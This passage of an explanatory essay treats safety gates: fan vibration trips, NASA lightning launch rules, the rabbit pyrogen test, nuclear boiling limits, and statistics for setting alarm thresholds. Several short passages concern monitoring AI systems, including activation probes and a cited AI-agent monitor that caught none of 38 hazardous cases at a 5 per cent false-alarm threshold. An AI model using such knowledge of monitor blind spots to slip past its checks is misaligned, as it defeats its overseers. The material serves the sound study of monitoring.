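# Using validated signals as safety gates before the cause of failure is understood

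## What a safety gate is and what it assumes

A safety gate is a rule that blocks, stops or redirects a process when a measured quantity crosses a set value. Gates shut down turbines and nuclear reactors, hold rockets on the launch pad and keep contaminated medicines inside the factory. Developers of AI systems now build them too. Engineers often install a gate before anyone can fully explain why the process fails, because they know from tests or long experience that a certain reading tends to come before the failure.

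### The parts of a gate

Suppose a cement works runs a 500-kilowatt fan on a steel frame, and the owners fear that the rotor will break up at full speed and throw metal through the casing. The break-up is the *hazard*, the harmful event or state that the gate exists to prevent. Once the rotor breaks up, it is too late to act, so engineers fix a sensor to the bearing housing and measure how fast the housing shakes, in millimetres per second. The vibration is the *signal*, a quantity that people can measure in time to act on. It is a *control signal* because it determines whether the fan keeps running. It is also a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for the hazard, since a fan can shake for months without breaking.

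The *mechanism* is the process that causes the hazard. Dust may have caked unevenly on the blades, a bearing may have worn, or a crack may be growing in the shaft, and the engineers do not need to know which. Their *gate* is the rule that the motor stops when vibration passes 11 mm/s. The *threshold* is 11 mm/s, which instrument engineers call a setpoint, and the *protective action* is cutting the power.

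The fan is invented, but the 11 mm/s figure comes from a real standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Mechanical Vibration* (2024), identical in text to the international standard ISO 20816-3, sorts machine vibration into four zones, A to D. For a large machine on a flexible support, the boundaries between zones are 3.5, 7.1 and 11.0 mm/s. New machines normally fall in zone A, and vibration in zone D is severe enough to cause damage. Operators set two limits. The ALARM limit is the machine's usual reading plus a quarter of zone B's upper limit, so a fan that normally runs at 3.0 mm/s gets an alarm at about 4.8 mm/s. Above that limit, the fan may keep running while people look for the reason. The TRIP limit depends on what the design can withstand, and the recommended maximum is 1.25 times zone C's upper limit, or 13.75 mm/s here. Above the TRIP limit, operators must reduce the vibration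 or shut the machine down at once.

Only the trip is a gate in the full sense. Stewart makes the same distinction in *Back to Basics 03*, an explainer for the safety certification firm exida. Stewart's example is a system that detects a fire but only sounds an alarm, which is incomplete because it does not bring anything to a safe state. Some gates do respond by referring the decision to a person, but they protect by holding the process until that person has decided.

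### What "validated" means

A signal is *validated* when tests have shown that it predicts the hazard under stated conditions, called the *validated range*. Validation shows that high readings and failures occur together, but not why the failures happen, so an engineer who has only the validated link has little basis for predictions outside that range.

By that definition, the vibration limits are validated rather loosely. The standard's zone boundaries come from basic mechanics and from experience with machines of each type, a tradition that goes back to T. C. Rathbone's work in the 1930s. The standard presents the numbers as guidelines and does not give the share of failures that a trip catches. It also does not cover the diagnosis of gears and bearings.

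A safety gate can miss a failure when its designers don't know the mechanism. For example, a growing crack in a rotor changes the vibration at multiples of the rotation frequency. These changes can be small compared with the ordinary once-per-turn vibration, so the overall reading may barely change. Someone who knows the mechanism can look for the crack by tracking separate frequencies, but an operator with only the overall reading may miss it.

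### Three kinds of gate

The fan's trip is a continuous gate because its sensor takes readings all the time and the trip can cut power to the motor at any moment. The boiling limit in a nuclear reactor is also a continuous gate, as are activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states while it handles a request.

A hold-point gate, which Stewart calls a permissive function, stops a process at a fixed step until conditions allow it to continue. Rocket launches in the United States have an elaborate one because a rocket climbing through electrified air can trigger lightning. Lightning triggered this way struck Apollo 12, which recovered, and destroyed Atlas/Centaur-67 in 1987. NASA's standard for lightning launch commit criteria (2023) therefore lists many conditions that launch operators must check before lift-off. One of them uses field mills, instruments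 that measure the electric field at the ground. If the field anywhere within 5 nautical miles of the flight path reaches 1,000 volts per metre, the operator must wait 15 minutes. There are narrow exceptions. For instance, the operator does not have to wait if the readings are below 1,500 volts per metre and there is no opaque cloud within 10 nautical miles. The operator must have clear and convincing evidence that the weather violates none of the criteria, and may not switch off an instrument to create the appearance of compliance.

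NASA reports that no other launch vehicle in the United States has intercepted or triggered lightning since the 1987 loss and the strict use of the criteria. This is a good record, but it doesn't show how many of the postponed launches lightning would have struck. Krider, Merceret and colleagues (2008) described the criteria as so conservative that they can seriously limit launches even in benign conditions.

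Release gates apply to a finished product. For most of a century the standard example was the rabbit test for pyrogens, substances that cause fever when they enter the blood. *Endotoxins from a Pharmacopoeial Point of View* (Franco, Garcia-Recio and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A technician injects the product into an ear vein of three rabbits and tracks their rectal temperature for three hours. Under the United States rules, the batch passes if no rabbit warms by 0.5 °C or more. Otherwise the laboratory tests five more rabbits, and the batch still passes if no more than three of the eight reach that rise and the eight rises total no more than 3.3 °C. Other authorities use the same signal with different thresholds. The International Pharmacopoeia sets the individual limit at 0.6 °C, while the Japanese rules use only the sum of the rises. If one rabbit warms by exactly 0.5 °C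 and the other two do not warm at all, the batch needs a retest in the United States but passes under the other two codes.

The kinds of gate differ in how much time they allow and in what happens after a miss. A continuous gate must work in seconds or less, but it takes another reading after every miss. A release gate can take an afternoon over each batch, but if it passes a bad one, the product goes to patients and there is no second reading to correct the mistake.

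### Four assumptions

All three kinds rest on the same four assumptions, and a gate can fail through any one of them.

**The signal predicts the hazard.** Proxies differ in how closely they track the danger. For a rocket, the electric field that matters is high in the air, but field mills measure the field at the ground. Weather Modification History's *Triggered lightning avoidance for space launches*, an undated web page, describes earlier launch rules based only on weather conditions. Nobody could measure the field aloft from the ground, and there was little quantitative data on what triggers the lightning, so the rate of false alarms was high.

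**The signal arrives in time.** Engineers in the process industries call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Detection, decision and action must fit within that period, even under the worst conditions. If a failing bearing could seize four seconds after its vibration reached 11 mm/s, and the trip needed six seconds, the gate would act too late to prevent the seizure, however well the vibration predicted it.

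**A safety gate assumes that its protective action works.** A heavy rotor coasts down after its power is cut, and on a flexible support it may pass through a critical speed at which it shakes harder than in normal running. The action can also create new dangers. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of adding a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay. Engineers then have to analyse what happens when the suppression system itself fails.

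**Conditions stay within the validated range.** The vibration zones apply to steady running at normal operating temperature. A healthy machine can shake more than usual while it starts up, so a limit meant for steady running may stop it unnecessarily. An overhaul can change the machine's usual reading, and then the operator has to revise the alarm. A neighbouring machine can also affect the reading by shaking the floor. The Bureau of Indian Standards tells operators who suspect this to stop the monitored machine and measure the remaining vibration.

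### Why engineers accept a gate without an explanation

People usually want to use a process before anyone fully understands why it fails. Hospitals needed injections in the 1920s, long before anyone could fully explain how a trace of contamination caused a fever. The injections could still be tested by giving them to a rabbit and taking its temperature, which requires no theory of fever.

For 55 years after a joint study brought the rabbit test into the United States Pharmacopoeia, manufacturers released or withheld injections without knowing which receptor the body uses to respond to endotoxin, the fever-causing poison of certain bacteria. Richard Pfeiffer described endotoxin in 1892, according to *Of Flies and Men*, a history of the field, and Florence Seibert developed the rabbit test between 1923 and 1925. In 1943 scientists identified endotoxin as a lipopolysaccharide, a compound of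 fat and sugar. American regulators and drug companies published the joint study that same year, according to Franco and colleagues. Chemists did not work out endotoxin's full structure until the 1980s, and *Innate Immune Regulation by Toll-Like Receptors in the Brain* dates the discovery of the receptor, TLR4, to 1998.

They did know that bacterial products caused fevers, so they knew what to look for. Gates usually begin with partial knowledge like this and can change as it grows. NASA's rationale for the launch criteria, published in 2016, describes how the rules grew from a relatively simple set in the mid-twentieth century, which NASA judges to have been inadequate, into a complex set that a panel of specialists in atmospheric electricity helped to develop.

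The EDQM (2025), which publishes the European Pharmacopoeia, ended the rabbit test's use in 57 texts from July 2025 and scheduled the removal of the test chapter for 1 January 2026. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Endotoxin testing milestone reached with European Pharmacopoeia's animal shift* explains that manufacturers now choose between two laboratory methods based on the risk that a product contains pyrogens other than endotoxin. One method detects only endotoxin, and the other measures how human immune cells respond to the sample. *Validation of the Monocyte Activation Test* uses equivalence to the rabbit test as the standard of proof for the cell method, so that method's link to fever in patients depends partly on how well rabbits predicted that fever.

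Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general reason why a gate can work with limited understanding. Engineers can often identify a region of operation in which a system stays safe, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a viability domain, and keep the system inside it with a relatively simple external device, a guard. A few external measurements may be enough, without a model of every internal detail. For example, doctors monitor an animal's health through temperature, breathing and heart rate, and operators monitor a reactor core through a few flows, temperatures, pressures and levels of nuclear activity.

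But someone must know where the safe region ends, and that knowledge must come from theory or tests. Reactor designers have plenty of both. Developers of general-purpose AI models have less, because they do not know in advance where people will use the models and so find it hard even to list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty but still recommend guards for such models, arguing that testing a model from the outside gives very low confidence in it. To make up for that, a guard needs stronger evidence for its signal and threshold than there is for the model.

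### Gates among other protections

A gate leaves the hazard in place and is meant to interrupt it before it causes harm. Safety engineers remove the hazard instead when they can. For example, they prevent fires by removing flammable material and sources of ignition. The fan's owners could filter the air so that no dust reaches the blades. They could also fit a casing strong enough to contain a broken rotor, which would protect people even if the trip failed.

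The process industries arrange such measures as layers of protection. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), a training presentation, reproduces the scheme from the industry's standard. Process design is at the core, followed by the ordinary control system, alarms, systems that prevent an accident, systems that limit its effects, and finally the emergency response of the plant and the surrounding community. Automatic gates belong mostly to the preventive layer. Each consists of a sensor, a logic solver that compares the reading with the threshold, and a final element, such as a valve or a switch, that acts.

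Layers multiply protection only to the extent that they fail independently. If two layers each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If both depend on the same vibration sensor, and that sensor causes most of the failures, both fail together close to once in 100 demands. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming independence even between programs that separate teams have written for the same job.

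Discussions of AI often call all of this "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study of the term, asks whether the idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. The metaphor hides how much a gate depends on its signal. A roadside rail is a passive barrier with no sensor or threshold, and it works on any car that hits it, whatever sent the car off the road. A filter on requests to a language model works only if its signal picks out the dangerous ones, so it is more like the fan's trip than the rail.

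## The boiling limit in nuclear reactors

The fuel in a water-cooled power reactor sits inside thin metal tubes. Engineers limit how much heat each tube may give off, because beyond a certain heat flow the water stops cooling the metal properly and the tube can soften or melt. Researchers still disagree about how that change begins, yet regulators have for decades licensed reactors with limits meant to prevent it. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019) collects what staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned from 40 years of reviewing the formulas that predict this change.

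### How boiling cools a fuel rod

A fuel rod is a stack of uranium pellets in a metal tube called the cladding. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the water around the rods is mostly liquid. Bubbles form on the hottest parts of the cladding, grow and break away, and cooler liquid takes their place. This process, called nucleate boiling, stirs the water and carries off a lot of heat while the cladding stays relatively cool.

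If a rod gives off too much heat, a layer of vapour covers its surface and keeps the liquid away. Heat can then leave only by conduction through the vapour and by radiation, which both remove little heat at normal cladding temperatures. The pellets keep producing heat at almost the same rate, so the cladding must get much hotter before it loses heat as fast as it receives it. It soon becomes too hot for water to wet, and the dry patch may spread along the rod. The heat flux (heat flow per unit of surface area) at which the vapour layer starts to form is the *critical heat flux*.

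The same crisis happens differently in boiling-water reactors. A thin film of water flows up each rod, surrounded by steam. Evaporation thins the film and the steam tears droplets from it, while other droplets land and replenish it. The crisis occurs when the film dries out, and the cladding usually heats up less dramatically than it does under a vapour film.

US rules require reactor designers to keep fuel from failing in normal operation and in "anticipated operational occurrences", the upsets expected during a plant's life. The NRC has long accepted a margin to the boiling crisis as one way to show that a design meets this requirement. The crisis is a convenient stand-in for the actual hazard, fuel damage, because researchers can trigger one in a laboratory and record when it starts.

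### A mechanism still in dispute

Kaizer and colleagues write that nobody fully understands the ultimate cause of the vapour film, although most suspect that crowded bubbles block the liquid. Zhao, Salko and Shirvan, in *Improved departure from nucleate boiling prediction in rod bundles*, sort the main theories since 1965 into six families, two of which have received most attention. In the bubble-crowding theory, bubbles pack so tightly near the wall that fresh liquid cannot reach it. In the sublayer theory, long blankets of vapour slide over a very thin layer of liquid, and the boiling crisis begins when that layer evaporates faster than new liquid can replace it.

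Either process would dry the surface and suddenly raise its temperature. Most published data come from thermocouples, which record the temperature rise but not how the bubbles behaved. Infrared cameras can map a boiling surface in much finer detail, but Zhao and colleagues found that researchers had used them only in pools or on flat plates at low pressure. Experiments support the sublayer theory only up to 2.4 megapascals, while a pressurised-water reactor runs at about 15.

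Other experiments point to different causes. *Experimental evidence of the vapor recoil mechanism in the boiling crisis* (2016) describes tests on hydrogen near its critical point, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. The results fitted a theory in which escaping vapour pushes the edge of a bubble outwards across the heater, and contradicted the classical theory of vapour columns. *Boiling crisis dynamics* (2018) also traces the crisis to spreading dry spots. *Percolative scale-free behavior in the boiling crisis* (2018) offers a statistical account based on experiments with water. In this account, bubbles interact at random near the wall until the patches they cover have no typical size.

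The basic science was still developing in 2026. *Scale-Separated Collective Bubble Nucleation and Departure* (2026) notes that most earlier work on neighbouring bubbles dealt with how they grow and leave the surface, and only a few studies examined how one bubble affects the formation of another.

Engineers have had to predict the crisis anyway. In *Predicting Departure from Nucleate Boiling with Advanced Data- and Physics-Driven Approaches*, Zhao (2018) counted more than 500 tools for doing so under steady conditions. The fitted formulas and lookup tables among them agree fairly well with particular sets of experiments but often fail outside the ranges those experiments covered.

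### From heated rods to a formula

A laboratory builds a copy of part of a fuel bundle, with electrically heated rods in place of the fuel. Its staff fix the pressure, the flow and the temperature of the incoming water, then raise the power slowly until a thermocouple reading inside a rod jumps, usually by 11 to 28 °C in under a second. They calculate the critical heat flux from the power at that moment and the known distribution of heat among the rods. The minimum jump that counts is somewhat arbitrary, and Kaizer and colleagues note that lowering it from about 17 °C to 11 °C could pick out a different rod.

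Developers then fit a formula to the results. Its inputs typically include the pressure, the flow, the share of steam in the water and the dimensions of the channel between the rods. Developers may base the formula's shape on physics, but they set its coefficients from the data, and the NRC's reviewers credit its physical insight only as far as its predictions demonstrate it. Kaizer and colleagues write that even a formula with guessed coefficients would be acceptable as long as tests had established its error.

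To measure that error, developers usually hold back 20 or 30 per cent of the tests and see how well the formula predicts them. They also have to choose which cell's prediction to compare with each test. In an example from Kaizer and colleagues, a computer model divides a bundle of 25 rods into 1,728 cells, each with its own predicted critical heat flux. If the readings from five thermocouples jump, and each rod touches four channels, the crisis could have started in any of 20 cells.

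Engineers use the prediction for the cell where the predicted critical heat flux is smallest relative to the actual heat flux, even if it is not one of those 20. They will have to do the same for a working reactor, where no thermocouple shows them the right place to look. The test therefore measures the error of the whole procedure, including the computer model of the water flow. If engineers change that model, they have to repeat the comparison.

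### The ratio limit and the 95/95 requirement

The signal is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, which is the critical heat flux predicted by a formula divided by the actual heat flux. At a ratio of 2, a fuel rod gives off half the heat that the formula predicts would start a boiling crisis. At 1, the formula predicts a crisis. Engineers set the limit above 1 to cover errors in the formula.

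Under the NRC's guidance for pressurised-water reactors, there should be a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the hottest rod avoids the boiling crisis (the 95/95 requirement). The usual criterion for boiling-water reactors is that at least 99.9 per cent of the rods avoid it.

An invented example shows how to derive a 95/95 limit. Suppose a laboratory has run about 500 tests and divided each measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. The ratios follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.09. A ratio below 1 is on the dangerous side because the crisis occurred at a lower heat flux than the formula predicted.

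The engineers need a lower bound that at least 95 per cent of all such results would exceed. If they knew the true mean and spread, they would subtract 1.645 standard deviations from the mean. But they have only a sample, whose spread may by chance be smaller than the true one, so they use a larger multiplier from published tables, called the tolerance factor, which is about 1.76 for 500 tests.

Lower bound = 1.00 − (1.76 × 0.09) = 0.842

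Limit on the ratio = 1 ÷ 0.842 = 1.188, which they round up to 1.19

Suppose the formula predicts that a rod's critical heat flux is 1.50 megawatts per square metre. Under the limit of 1.19, the rod may give off at most 1.50 ÷ 1.19, or 1.260. The lower bound puts the true critical value at 1.262 or more, so the rod stays just below it. With only 30 tests and the same mean and spread, the factor would be 2.22 and the limit would rise to 1.25. The plant would have to run its hottest rod at a lower power only because the laboratory had run fewer tests.

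The remaining 5 per cent applies to a rod exactly at the limit, not to the share of reactors that suffer a crisis. Most rods run well below the limit. The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. When they do not, engineers can use a method by the statistician Samuel Wilks that does not require a bell curve but needs at least 59 tests. Engineers allow separately for errors in the plant's own instruments.

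No instrument measures the ratio directly. *On a Best-Estimate Approach to the Calculation of Dryout Probability* (Adamsson and Le Corre, 2011) makes this point about the equivalent ratio for boiling-water reactors, which it calls a figure of merit with no physical scale of its own. Engineers therefore simulate the plant's expected upsets in advance and check that the smallest ratio anywhere in the core stays above the limit. They use the same predictions to set operating limits and alarms.

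### What the regulator checks

If a formula predicts well under most conditions and badly under a few, a single standard deviation can hide the bad predictions because it is calculated from all the results together. Much of the NRC staff's framework deals with this problem.

The framework is a general safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for trusting a formula of this kind. It rests on the claims that the experimental data are appropriate, that the formula has a logical form, and that its validation is sufficient. Kaizer and colleagues break these into smaller claims and rank the evidence that could support each one. The strongest evidence that a formula includes every input it needs would be a proof from first principles, but they know of no complete first-principles account that could supply one. Reviewers usually accept a formula if its inputs are those that earlier formulas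 used and that have the largest known effects.

The staff published the framework in March 2019 as NUREG/KM-0013, a draft for comment. The NRC's list of such publications, last updated in August 2025, still shows it as a draft, but reviewers have applied parts of it in several licensing reviews.

**Sparse regions.** Developers normally state a formula's range as a minimum and a maximum for each input, because a computer can check those easily. With two inputs, the permitted range is a rectangle. Suppose a laboratory ran its low-pressure tests only at low flow and its high-pressure tests only at high flow. A reactor at low pressure and high flow would pass both range checks, even though no test had combined those conditions. One engineer described the region where people expect to use a formula as a "hyper-jelly bean". Real formulas may have six or more inputs, and the equivalent of the rectangle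 then has many corners with no test data.

Reviewers ask for plots of each pair of inputs to find gaps in the test data. If a reactor could operate in a gap, the developer has to justify using the formula there, for instance by showing that it errs on the safe side, or add a penalty to the limit. Kaizer and colleagues knew of no precise rule for how much data is enough, so reviewers compare the density of tests with the density for formulas they approved earlier.

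A formula can also have a non-conservative subregion, where its predictions are unsafe despite plenty of data. The traditional check is to plot the formula's errors against one input at a time and look for a trend. Kaizer (2015) tested this check by planting a region of unsafe predictions in a critical heat flux formula. The usual methods missed it, but a new method that examines several inputs together found it.

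An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 150 of the 500 tests were at low pressure, and in 20 of those, all at high flow, the crisis came at 80 per cent of the predicted heat flux. The other 130 agree with the formula on average. The low-pressure tests then average 0.97 of the predicted heat flux, a difference that would be hard to notice on a plot. Yet 0.80 is below the bound of 0.842, so a typical rod at low pressure and high flow could reach the crisis while its ratio was still above 1.19.

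The problem also arises in real reviews. Kaizer and colleagues report that the new method has recently revealed several such regions, which led to more analysis or testing. The method can handle only three inputs at once, and a clean result shows only that it found no obvious bad region. Repeated searching can also produce false positives. Someone who runs 14 statistical tests on uniform data, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, has a better than even chance of finding at least one difference that is not there.

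Engineers are not supposed to use a critical heat flux formula outside the range in which it was tested. The NRC's reviewers generally expect the computer code to flag an error if this happens, and some codes stop at once. When a main steam line breaks, for example, the pressure can fall far below its normal value, so engineers often switch to a separate low-pressure formula. They routinely make one exception, which is to apply the formulas to upsets in which power and flow change quickly, even though laboratories measure the critical heat flux by raising the power slowly. This has usually proved conservative, and Zhao cites experiments in which the critical heat flux was significantly higher during fast changes.

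### Machine-learned predictors

Neural networks now predict the critical heat flux more accurately than most older formulas, but they have the same problems with tested ranges. Researchers have trained many of them on nearly 25,000 measurements that the NRC released in 2019, all from single heated tubes. In a reactor, water also flows sideways between the rods, and the grids that hold the rods disturb the flow.

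In *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) tried three predictors trained on tube data on eight tests of a 25-rod bundle. The most accurate was a network that corrects a standard lookup table. The table alone predicted critical heat fluxes 13 to 28 per cent too low. The corrected predictions ranged from 15 per cent too low to 14 per cent too high, but six of the eight were too high, which is the unsafe direction. The 95/95 calculation can compensate for this kind of bias by raising the limit, but it needs far more than eight tests to do so reliably.

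In September, a larger comparison, *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), used 4,863 bundle tests from a collection published in 1982. The best predictor was again a network that corrects the lookup table. Its median error was 15.5 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for the table alone and 24.5 per cent for an older formula designed for bundles. All the methods now tended to predict too low, which is the safe direction. However, the network's median error on bundles was more than double the 6.9 per cent that the same type of network had on tubes.

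The comparison also measured how far the bundles lay from the training data. When each input was checked separately, 67 per cent of the bundle conditions fell within the range of the tube data. When the inputs were checked together, 49 per cent fell within the combinations that the tube tests had covered, or 36 per cent for networks that also used the heated length. Another input, the heated diameter, is the tube's own diameter in a tube but describes the channel between rods in a bundle. In a third of the bundle conditions, it exceeded the largest value in the training data.

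The tube tests also heated the water evenly along the tube, whereas reactor fuel heats it unevenly. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (2025) gathers older measurements taken with uneven heating for the second phase of an international benchmark of machine-learned predictors. The rules for accepting such predictors are less advanced. According to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, a subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers is working on a general framework, and one difficulty is making it fit many different fields.

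### How close the limit is to the hazard

The ratio limit is a proxy for damaged cladding, and it is normally conservative. A rod that crosses the limit has probably not reached a boiling crisis, and even if it has, the rod may not have failed.

*RIA Fuel Rod Failure Threshold*, an industry report on sudden power surges, draws on a 1979 review by Van Houten of more than 600 rods from five test programmes, which examined what happened to rods that kept running after the boiling crisis had begun. Whether the cladding failed depended on how hot it became and for how long. Above about 700 °C, cladding reacts rapidly with steam and can turn brittle, so it may survive a short time under a vapour film but break after a longer one. Later tests at the Halden reactor in Norway, in which rods repeatedly passed 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), fitted the same pattern.

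This caution reduces output. Furlong and colleagues note that the critical heat flux ultimately limits many operating reactors and affects how fully they can use their fuel.

The limit is conservative only when a fuel rod fails from overheating. If a control rod shoots out of a reactor that is idling at zero power, the power can surge and fall again within 20 milliseconds. Long use narrows the gap between the fuel pellets and the cladding, so pellets expanding during the surge can crack the cladding before enough heat reaches its surface to start a boiling crisis. The ratio does not detect this kind of failure. The industry report therefore proposes a separate threshold for such surges, based on the heat stored in the fuel, and keeps the boiling limit for events that start at power.

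Engineers are also discussing a limit more closely tied to damage. *Investigating Post-CHF Heat Transfer Behavior During Dryout and Rewet Cycles* (Moon, Allar and Pacheco Duarte) describes proposals to judge newer, more heat-resistant fuel materials by time and temperature instead of by the critical heat flux, similar to the existing cladding oxidation limit for loss-of-coolant accidents. Such a rule could allow a fuel rod to go through a brief boiling crisis. Engineers would then have to predict how hot the cladding gets after the crisis begins, and those predictions are still very uncertain.

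## How much evidence shows that a signal predicts a failure

Reactor engineers can test a boiling formula hundreds of times, because laboratory staff can trigger a boiling crisis at will. Designers of other safety gates may have only a few examples of the failure, or none. The number of examples limits what they can claim about a gate, and they can calculate that limit with simple arithmetic.

### Two error rates and a ranking score

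A gate can miss a failure or fire when nothing is wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of hazardous cases in which the gate fires, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases in which it fires. Both depend on the threshold. If the cement works lowered its fan's trip threshold from 11 to 8 mm/s, the trip would catch more failures but also stop the fan more often when it is healthy.

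Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare signals before choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random hazardous case scores above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every hazardous case scores above every harmless one.

Two signals with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a particular threshold. Suppose engineers have old vibration and bearing temperature records for 4 fans that later broke and 20 that did not, which makes 80 pairs of one broken fan and one healthy fan.

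- **Vibration:** Two healthy fans shook the most, followed by the 4 broken ones and then the other 18 healthy ones. Each broken fan outranks 18 healthy fans, so the signal ranks 72 of the 80 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.90.
- **Temperature:** Three of the broken fans ran hotter than every healthy one, and the fourth ran hotter than 12 of them. That also makes 72 correct pairs and an AUROC of 0.90.

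Suppose the owners will accept one false alarm among the 20 healthy fans, a rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, a vibration threshold catches none of the four broken fans, while a temperature threshold catches three.

The AUROC does not show this difference because it covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that a monitor for an AI agent had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 hazardous cases at a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms.

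### Why most alarms can be false

Even a gate with good error rates can give mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is hazardous, and a gate has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. In 100,000 cases, the results would on average be:

| | Gate fires | Gate stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cases | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

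The gate fires 5,090 times, and only 95 of those alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are real. Harmless cases outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, so the 5 per cent of harmless cases that set off the gate far outnumber the 95 per cent of hazardous cases that do.

A test can hide this problem. Hazardous cases are scarce, so testers may collect as many as they can find and add a similar number of harmless ones. With 100 of each, the same gate would give 95 real alarms and 5 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be real even though its two error rates had not changed. To predict that share in actual use, engineers also need the *base rate*, which is how often the hazard occurs there.

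In this example, better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the gate caught all 100 hazardous cases, 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. If its false alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent instead, almost half would be real. The original alarm still raises the chance of a hazard from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent, which may justify a quick second check but is weak grounds for an expensive shutdown.

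### The 59-sample rule

Engineers who want a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent will miss that target about half the time if they set the threshold so that exactly 5 per cent of a sample of harmless cases score above it. The highest scores vary by chance from sample to sample, and this threshold leaves no margin for that variation. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 harmless cases. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false alarm rate below 5 per cent.

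A safer method is to set the threshold at the highest score in the sample. To see how large the sample must be, imagine the score that exactly 5 per cent of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if every case in the sample falls below that score. Each case has a 0.95 chance of doing so, and for *n* independent cases the chance that they all do is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence need this chance to be at most 0.05:

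0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4

Engineers need at least 59 independent harmless cases to say with 95 per cent confidence that a gate's false alarm rate is at most 5 per cent, provided the gate fires only above the highest score among those cases. The 95 per cent confidence means that if many teams each drew their own 59 cases, at least 95 per cent of them would set a threshold that met the target. Wilks's method for reactor limits needs at least 59 tests for the same reason.

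Stricter targets require more cases. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) lists sample sizes from the same formula for reactor calculations. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent increases the number of cases from 59 to 90, while cutting the permitted rate from 5 to 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence increases it to 299.

The highest of 59 scores is usually higher than it needs to be, and using it as a gate's threshold causes the gate to miss hazards. Hallee drew 59 values from a bell curve 10,000 times, and the highest averaged 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, although only 1.645 was needed. With 153 cases, engineers can use the fourth-highest score and still meet the 95/95 requirement. In Hallee's simulation, that score averaged 1.99 standard deviations above the mean.

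The rule doesn't measure how well a gate detects failures, as Gao also points out. Suppose the fan's owners gave each of 59 healthy fans a random number and set the threshold at the highest number. This gate would satisfy the rule, but it would be useless because it would stop failing fans no more often than healthy ones.

The same reasoning applies to detection, but engineers then need 59 independent hazardous cases and a threshold just below the lowest score among them. Such cases may be hard to find. Tong and colleagues applied their method to data for forecasting state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one. The method uses half of those 60 cases to build the signal, which leaves 30 to set the threshold. To be 90 per cent confident of missing at most 5 per cent of mass killings, engineers would need 45. Tong and colleagues suggest that a limit of 20 per cent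 on missed killings might be reasonable for users who can accept a false alarm rate of up to 40 per cent.

### What a record without failures shows

Engineers may also have a record of trials without failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is the largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5 per cent, or about 3/n. With 59 trials, the limit is about 5 per cent, which matches the 59-sample rule.

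In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication cannot rule out a rate of 3 per cent. Likewise, a gate that has caught all 300 hazards in a test could still miss 1 in 100.

The result is an upper limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations out of caution can backfire. Suppose an established operation has a complication rate of 1 per cent, and a new one has caused no complications in 100 patients. A hospital that used the upper limit of 3 per cent for the new operation would treat it as three times as dangerous, without any evidence that it is worse. The paper recommends using everything known about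 the event and the full range of uncertainty.

### Catastrophes too rare to test for

Designers of civil aircraft often have to keep catastrophic failures of a critical system below one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that this requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

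Direct testing would take too long to show that a system meets the requirement. By the 3/n formula, engineers would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing many copies at once shortens this time, but not enough. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an average wait of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

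Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how far a record without failures should change someone's beliefs. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose the observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another *t* hours is:

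t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

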